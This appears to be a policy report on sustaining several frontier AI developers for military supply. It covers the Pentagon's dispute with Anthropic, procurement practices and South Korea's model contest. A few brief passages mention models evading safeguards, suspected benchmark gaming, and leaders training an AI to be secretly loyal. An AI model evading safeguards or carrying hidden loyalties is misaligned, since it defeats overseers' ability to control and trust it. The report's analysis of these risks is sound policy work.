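At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry is reasonable but applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

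On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The company argues that it gives the Secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

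Even if Anthropic won its cases outright, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier and could use its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Anthropic's products. The cases are about whether it can also label the company a security risk and keep Claude out of other contractors' work for the military.

The answer will affect the remaining suppliers too. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Seventeen former officials made a similar argument in a brief, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). If they are right, some companies may avoid military work, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. There is little sign of this so far, as eight companies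 signed up within three months of the dispute.

### What Congress has proposed

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers, but it addresses security, not competition. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported in October that the bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose who can access their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and report serious incidents, such as theft, within 72 hours. The bill had not become law at the time.

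The bill might help the Pentagon find out whether its suppliers share a weakness, because companies would also have to report vulnerabilities and cases in which their models evaded safeguards. But it would not require the Pentagon to keep a second developer. The paperwork would cost suppliers money, though the $100 million threshold would exempt the smallest ones.

### Which older practice does this resemble?

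The Pentagon has approved AI models that their developers built mainly for other customers. The closest parallel is the Air Force's purchase of launches from SpaceX, which had not developed its rocket mainly for the military. This approach is much cheaper than funding a second design, as the Air Force partly did for General Electric's fighter engine. It also avoids the delays of leader-follower contracting, in which one company must teach a rival to make its product.

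This approach is weak because the Pentagon has little say over whether these developers survive. The four contracts of 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total and paid for military uses of AI, not for training new frontier models. If one developer ran out of money or merged with another, the Pentagon would lose a supplier unless it was willing to pay much more.

The new arrangement protects the Pentagon well if a supplier refuses its terms or falls behind competitors, provided the other suppliers' models are approved and ready to use. It protects less well against design faults, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Excluding Anthropic probably weakens that protection a little further, because it leaves one fewer separately developed model to compare with the others.

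The dispute also shows a difference between AI developers and chip makers, which could ignore the military's terms once they had enough civilian customers. The Pentagon has more power over an AI developer than its own purchases alone would give it, because its contractors are customers too. Anthropic could afford to lose a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, but it told the California court that reinstating all the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, largely because defence contractors and related customers would leave.

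Armed forces that wanted two suppliers have usually tried to keep the losing company in the market. The Navy, for example, guaranteed each Tomahawk maker part of the order. The Pentagon has made Anthropic no such offer. To return, Anthropic would need new contract terms, new testing and, unless the courts intervene, an official decision to lift the label.

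## Which defence practices could keep several frontier AI developers going?

Most defence practices would do more to help a government switch between AI developers than to help a developer survive. The leading developers earn so much from other customers that military orders hardly affect their finances, and keeping a weaker developer at the frontier entirely with public money could cost $18 billion a year. Portability requirements are much cheaper, but they help only while several good developers exist. South Korea began funding five competing teams in 2025, and by October 2026 its officials thought they would have to concentrate their funding to get near the frontier. People disagree about whether several developers are safer than one.

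### How AI differs from weapons

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit sold in the country and could set terms for its suppliers. It buys a far smaller share of AI. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. The table compares that sum with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year. The first two revenue figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* and the third from the investment site Augment.

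| Date | Annualised revenue ($ billion) | $100 million as a share of it (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 4 | 2.5 |
| January 2026 | 9 | 1.1 |
| May 2026 | 47 | 0.2 |

These shares are rough because companies calculate annualised revenue in different ways. They also exclude purchases by other agencies and by defence contractors. Even so, the military's share of AI revenue fell by nine-tenths in ten months, while its share of chip sales took 16 years to fall that far.

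The contract is even smaller compared with the cost of computing. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, mentions a reported deal under which Anthropic rents computers from its competitor xAI for $1.25 billion a month. The full $200 million would pay for about five days of that rent.

The Pentagon also could not easily pay for another company like Anthropic. By late October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had roughly $800 billion in computing commitments (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OpenAI raised $122 billion in March alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By comparison, the F-35's second engine had cost about $2.5 billion when Congress gave it up as too expensive.

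A second developer costs much less if its model can be some way behind the leaders' models. Kan, Wang and Patel estimate in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (2026) that Motif Technologies, a South Korean start-up with fewer than 30 people, used about $15 million worth of computing, including experiments, to develop its Motif 3 model. They consider it the best open model made outside China.

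An AI model is easier to copy than a weapon. A second manufacturer of a missile needs drawings, tooling and months of practice. A company with suitable computers can run a copy of another developer's weights, and the copy will behave like the original. But to train the next model, the company would also need the training data, the software and people who know how to use them.

Private investors and customers paid for most of these designs, so the developers own them. The Air Force, by contrast, could make Douglas share its ejection seat because it had sponsored the seat's development. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) recommends contracts that give the government unlimited rights to any model trained on data it supplies, including the model's weights. Suppliers would keep technology they bring to the contract unless it causes lock-in. So if the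 Pentagon paid to adapt a commercial model, the developer could still argue that it owned the original weights, which the adapted version would need to run.

Models also age much faster than weapons. Bright and colleagues put the Pentagon's usual purchasing time at two to five years, while AI development cycles take months. A licence for today's best model may be worth little by the time another company has permission to use it. But short cycles help a developer that has fallen behind, because it can try to catch up with its next model, whereas the loser of a fighter contest may wait many years for another chance.

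### Making a developer license its weights

A government could require the leading developer to license its weights to a competitor. The main benefit would be secure supply, since the competitor could keep the same model running if the leading developer went bankrupt or refused to serve the state. Like any licensed copy, the competitor's model would share any flaws in the original design.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests a limited form of this. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) The leading developer would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one. Effective computation counts both the calculations used and improvements in method. Buyers would stay about a year behind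 if the leader's effective computation grew tenfold every year, and six months behind if it grew a hundredfold.

Forethought's proposal is meant to stop one developer from gaining an overwhelming lead, rather than to give the armed forces a second supplier. The rule would apply automatically to each new generation, so it avoids the weakness that let Intel withhold the 80386. But regulators would have to measure effective computation, and they would depend on the leader for most of the information. A leader that had to sell its older models would also earn less from them and might invest less in new ones. Every buyer would have to protect the weights from theft as effectively as the original developer does.

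Some companies already publish their models' weights voluntarily, which gives a government a cheap fallback but doesn't commit the companies to publishing the next version. Kan and colleagues point out that licences are getting stricter. For example, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to models must negotiate separately with the Chinese developer Moonshot before offering Moonshot's Kimi K3.

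Open weights can also make developers less independent of each other. The South Korean internet company Naver announced that it was basing its HyperCLOVA X models on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra and adding its own data and training. This saves Naver much of the cost of building a model from scratch, but a government that counted Naver's and Nvidia's models as two independent designs would be partly double-counting.

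### Splitting the orders

Splitting purchases between suppliers wastes less money for AI than for missiles, because a developer trains a model once, however many customers use it. Most of the extra cost comes from testing a second model and connecting it to government systems.

But a split order would do little to keep a frontier developer in business. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on AI and guarantees 40 per cent of it to the weaker of two developers. If that company spends $15 billion a year on computing, the $400 million would cover less than 3 per cent of that, too little to pay for its next model. The order would still keep its current model tested and its staff cleared for secret work, which would be useful if the other supplier suddenly refused to cooperate.

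The same $400 million would transform a small developer, since it is more than 25 times what Motif spent on computing for its model. Orders can also help a small company find other customers. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) quotes an academic who wants the South Korean government to be the first customer of domestic AI companies, because many have good technology but no sales record to show buyers.

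A familiar risk of a guaranteed share is that the weaker company charges more because it cannot lose that share. Staff might also avoid the worse model. The government would then be paying for a second source that nobody had practised using, and might discover its faults only in an emergency.

### Reserving work or computing capacity

Reserving work for a supplier keeps its team together so that it can compete later. The US Navy did this for Electric Boat, and a government could do it for an AI developer by giving it a project of its own or lending it computers.

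Computers have one advantage over shipyards as a form of support, which is that a government that owns them can lend them to someone else if the first developer fails. But they soon become outdated, and they help a developer only if it is behind because it lacks computers. A company with poor methods or too few good researchers would probably stay behind. Lending several developers capacity in the same data centre would also mean that one power failure could stop them all.

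Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is trying this with small sums and many teams. In July 2026 it selected ten European teams that hope to build frontier developers over the next decade, each eligible for up to €26.5 million (SPRIND 2026). The €125 million budget would pay only four of them the maximum, so most teams will presumably receive less or drop out. The maximum is more than the $17 million that Kan and colleagues say Motif has raised, so it could pay for a credible start, but it could not keep a team at the frontier.

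### Reviewing mergers

Merger review preserves existing bidders. A government can stop the two best developers from merging, or stop a company that controls essential supplies from buying one of its customers. Such review costs the state little and helps with price, future supply and design diversity.

Ownership of computing capacity may matter as much in AI as ownership of rocket motors does in missiles. Anthropic reportedly rents computers from xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, also sells a competing model. SpaceX could raise the price or decline to renew the contract. Ordinary merger review does not cover rental contracts, and building enough data centres to avoid them would be expensive.

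Blocking a merger also cannot create enough revenue for two companies. Forethought argues that two developers can survive despite high costs if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. Suppose customers spend $50 billion a year and each developer costs $20 billion a year to run. Two developers would receive $25 billion each and survive, while three would receive about $17 billion each and lose money. But this assumes that competition does not change total revenue. If competition cut prices by 30 per cent and sales did not grow, the two would share $35 billion and neither would cover its costs. A government that blocked their merger might then lose one of them anyway, along with its researchers.

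### Requiring portability

Portability requirements make it easier to replace one supplier with another. Bright and colleagues recommend packaging software so that it runs on any cloud provider's computers, storing data in open formats, and connecting models through a common interface instead of each developer's own. They also recommend contract terms that cover data export and help with switching suppliers.

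Keeping several suppliers makes supply more secure and gives the buyer some bargaining power. Lock-in can be costly even for ordinary office software. Bright and colleagues cite the US Department of Agriculture, which paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google Workspace would have cost, because switching would have been even more expensive.

Their evidence that portability works for military AI is weaker. They point to Pentagon experiments in which a layer of software combined data from many systems regardless of manufacturer. The experiments show that data can move between systems, but each new model would still need its own testing. Several of the authors work for GBL Systems, a company whose software engineers could benefit from such work.

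Portability does nothing to keep a weak developer in business and could hurt it, because users who can change models in an afternoon can all move to the best one as soon as it appears. Lock-in disadvantages the buyer, but it gives a developer that has fallen behind some revenue while it tries to catch up. A state that wants several developers to survive may therefore need to combine portability with guaranteed orders. The shared interface also needs protection, because a fault there could cut users off from every model at once.

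### The cost of a second frontier developer

Suppose a state wants a second developer at the frontier and no private investor will pay for it. A rough estimate of the yearly cost needs three assumptions:

- Computing costs $15 billion a year, the same as Anthropic's reported deal with xAI.
- Staff, data and everything else add a fifth, or $3 billion.
- The developer has no other income.

The state would pay $18 billion a year. That is 45 times the most the Pentagon could have paid per year under its four 2025 contracts, assuming they all had two-year terms like Anthropic's.

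The estimate could be too high or too low. If the developer's sales covered a third of its costs, the state would pay $12 billion. But Anthropic's $800 billion in computing commitments would come to $80 billion a year if spread over ten years. Much of that capacity will serve paying customers, but a company with only $15 billion of computing might not keep up for long.

A government with a more modest goal could spend far less. South Korea plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a developer that can compete with the best Chinese open models. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state will spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and the rest on data, and that private companies must match its investment.

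| Target | Assumption | Yearly cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| The leading American models | State pays for everything | $18 billion |
| The best Chinese open models | South Korea's investment lasts three years | $1.2 billion |
| Motif 3 | Two similar models a year, computing only | $30 million |

Whether $18 billion is worth paying depends on how bad it would be to have no working developer. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of failing the state in a given year. If the correlation between their failures is 0.1, adding a second developer lowers the chance of having none from 10 to 1.9 per cent. To justify spending $18 billion on that 8.1-point reduction, losing all supply would have to cost the state more than about $220 billion. If the correlation is 0.5, the second developer lowers the risk by only 4.5 points, and the loss would have to exceed $400 billion.

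The United States does not face this choice now, because private money already supports several frontier developers there. It would get much more for its money by keeping two or three of their models tested and ready. The choice matters more for countries without a frontier developer, and it would also matter more if American investors stopped funding the weaker companies.

### South Korea's national contest

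Countries without a frontier developer depend on what the American and Chinese governments allow. Kan and colleagues note that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra also faced delays. Three American developers may therefore give a foreign state no more security than one, since the US government could restrict them all at once.

South Korea announced a contest in June 2025 to develop domestic models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best. Fifteen groups of companies and research bodies applied. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) lists Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage as the leaders of the five winning groups. The groups were to share support worth 200 billion won (about $150 million), including processors and data. The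 government planned to judge them every six months and cut their number to four, then three, then two. Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million.

The judges awarded up to 40 points for standard tests, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for users' experience. In January 2026 they eliminated NC AI, which came last, and disqualified Naver. The rules allowed open-source designs but required each team to train the weights from scratch. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that Naver had used outside encoders, the components that convert images and sound into a form the model can process.

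Naver's encoders came from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Kan and colleagues say the government clarified the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. The rule makes sense if the aim is an independent design, because a shared encoder could give two models the same fault. But the teams also trained on data that the government bought for all of them, which may have made their models more alike.

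Motif won the empty place in a second competition, but the judges eliminated the team in August. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the four teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several standard tests.

| Team | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
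| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the science ministry considered Motif's technology outstanding but its model less usable and harder to apply. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. Kan and colleagues find the result baffling. They complain that users knew which company had made each model, and that experts judged vague qualities, such as "ecosystem impact", that favour large companies.

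One possible explanation was that Motif had trained its model to do well on the tests. At the ministry's request, the organisation that runs the index checked for this and found no sign of systematic memorisation (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). The ministry also had some reason to look beyond test scores, because a government needs a supplier that can support a model for years, and a company of fewer than 30 people may struggle to do that. But the government could have helped Motif provide that support. Kan and colleagues fear that the company will now have to move abroad to find money.

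The three remaining teams each received about 1,000 Nvidia processors for the second half of the year. Renting them would cost about 40 billion won, or $30 million, per team. By then officials doubted that this was enough. In September the ministry was reviewing the whole contest. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes the independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon, who opposed the review. He said that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began, and wrote that "what was lacking was our strategy."

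In October the government decided to continue the contest and add a separate frontier programme. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister responsible, said companies and experts broadly agreed that South Korea could not catch up by dividing its resources. In an interview (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*), he said competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, but he thought a model close to China's best was achievable.

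The contest's judges are due to choose two finalists in February 2027, and the frontier programme is scheduled to start in March. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who doubts that anybody will use the contest's models if the frontier programme produces a better one. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argues that industry also needs cheaper, more specialised models. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a budget with 9.4 trillion won for AI. According to 김, it includes 4.6 trillion won for processors, data and talent to start work on a top-level model.

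The contest kept several teams working and produced four internationally recognised models for less than a tenth of what the state now plans to invest in the frontier programme. It did less to keep the losers available. Naver won other state work. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the company leads a group of 32 companies and institutions developing a cybersecurity model, with up to 256 government-funded processors for ten months. This resembles the work navies reserve for a weaker shipyard, but the ministry said it would make no special arrangement for Motif.

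### Is one project safer than several?

The discussion so far assumes that several developers are better than one. Some people would prefer a single government-led project to build AGI, because they think competition between developers is dangerous. Forethought's note on whether Western governments should merge their developers into one finds the answer very unclear, but its best guess is that merging them would do more harm than good.

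The most common argument for a single project is that competing developers race each other. A developer that expects a competitor to release a stronger model next month has less time for safety tests, and one that pauses alone may lose customers. Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 provides some evidence of this pressure. In Mowshowitz's summary, the company would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to have AI improve itself. Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about every threat to their business, so the filing may overstate the pressure, but it hardly suggests that a developer could easily stop on its own.

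A single project could pause without needing competitors to agree, and could share safety research among all its staff. Forethought replies that regulation could slow several developers too, and that competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's models and publish research to look more responsible. Teams within one project might also race each other. The benefit of merging therefore depends partly on whether governments can regulate several frontier developers well, which nobody has yet tested.

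Combining all Western computers in a single project might speed it up and give it a long enough lead over China to pause safely. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and politicians who had created the project to beat China would find it awkward to stop it. Bureaucracy could also slow the project down, which some of its supporters would welcome because slower progress leaves more time for safety work.

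Having several developers also gives spies more sets of weights to steal. If each of three developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing its weights to a spy this year, the chance of at least one theft is about 14 per cent. A single project would be safer unless its own risk were nearly three times that of each smaller developer. It would probably have better security, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks a government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them.

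Forethought prefers several AI developers mainly because a single one would concentrate power. If one project had the only advanced AI, nobody outside it would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The people in charge could more easily train the AI to be secretly loyal to them, and a small group might use it to seize power. A single project could have formal checks on its leaders, but once they had enough power, they could ignore or remove those checks more easily than they could remove a competitor.

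The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that competition among suppliers prevents any one company from dictating how the armed forces use AI, but also gives the government more power over developers. The government can replace a company that objects to a use, so a developer's refusal is a weaker check on the state than it would be if that developer were the only one.

Supporters of keeping several developers add that a fault in one company's model need not disable every system, and that outsiders can find mistakes by comparing models. Models from different companies share some errors, so both benefits are smaller than they would be if their errors were independent. A government could also get some of the benefit of comparison within a single programme, as the United States does by running two nuclear weapon laboratories.

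Much of the disagreement is about which disaster people think is more likely. Every additional developer makes it more likely that somebody builds a dangerously misaligned model. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many others do, and says that a higher estimate could change its conclusion. People who worry more about dictatorship than about misaligned AI have good reason to want several developers. The case for a single developer is stronger for those who worry more about misalignment, provided that developer would be more careful.

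Forethought suggests an arrangement between the two, in which a central project only trains the basic model and tests its safety, while private companies adapt the model and sell it. This would limit the project's power and give customers a choice of seller, but every product would start from the same weights and could share their flaws. Another such suggestion is to keep several developers but require each to get approval from a central body before it trains a much more capable model. That would preserve separate designs, and it might reduce racing if the body were competent and independent enough to refuse approval.

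Several governments could also share a project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which is described as work in progress, examines whether such a project would be desirable and what the best feasible version might look like. If several countries had a say, no single government could control the AI, which would address part of the worry about power. The governments would still need to decide whether to build one model or pay for a second.
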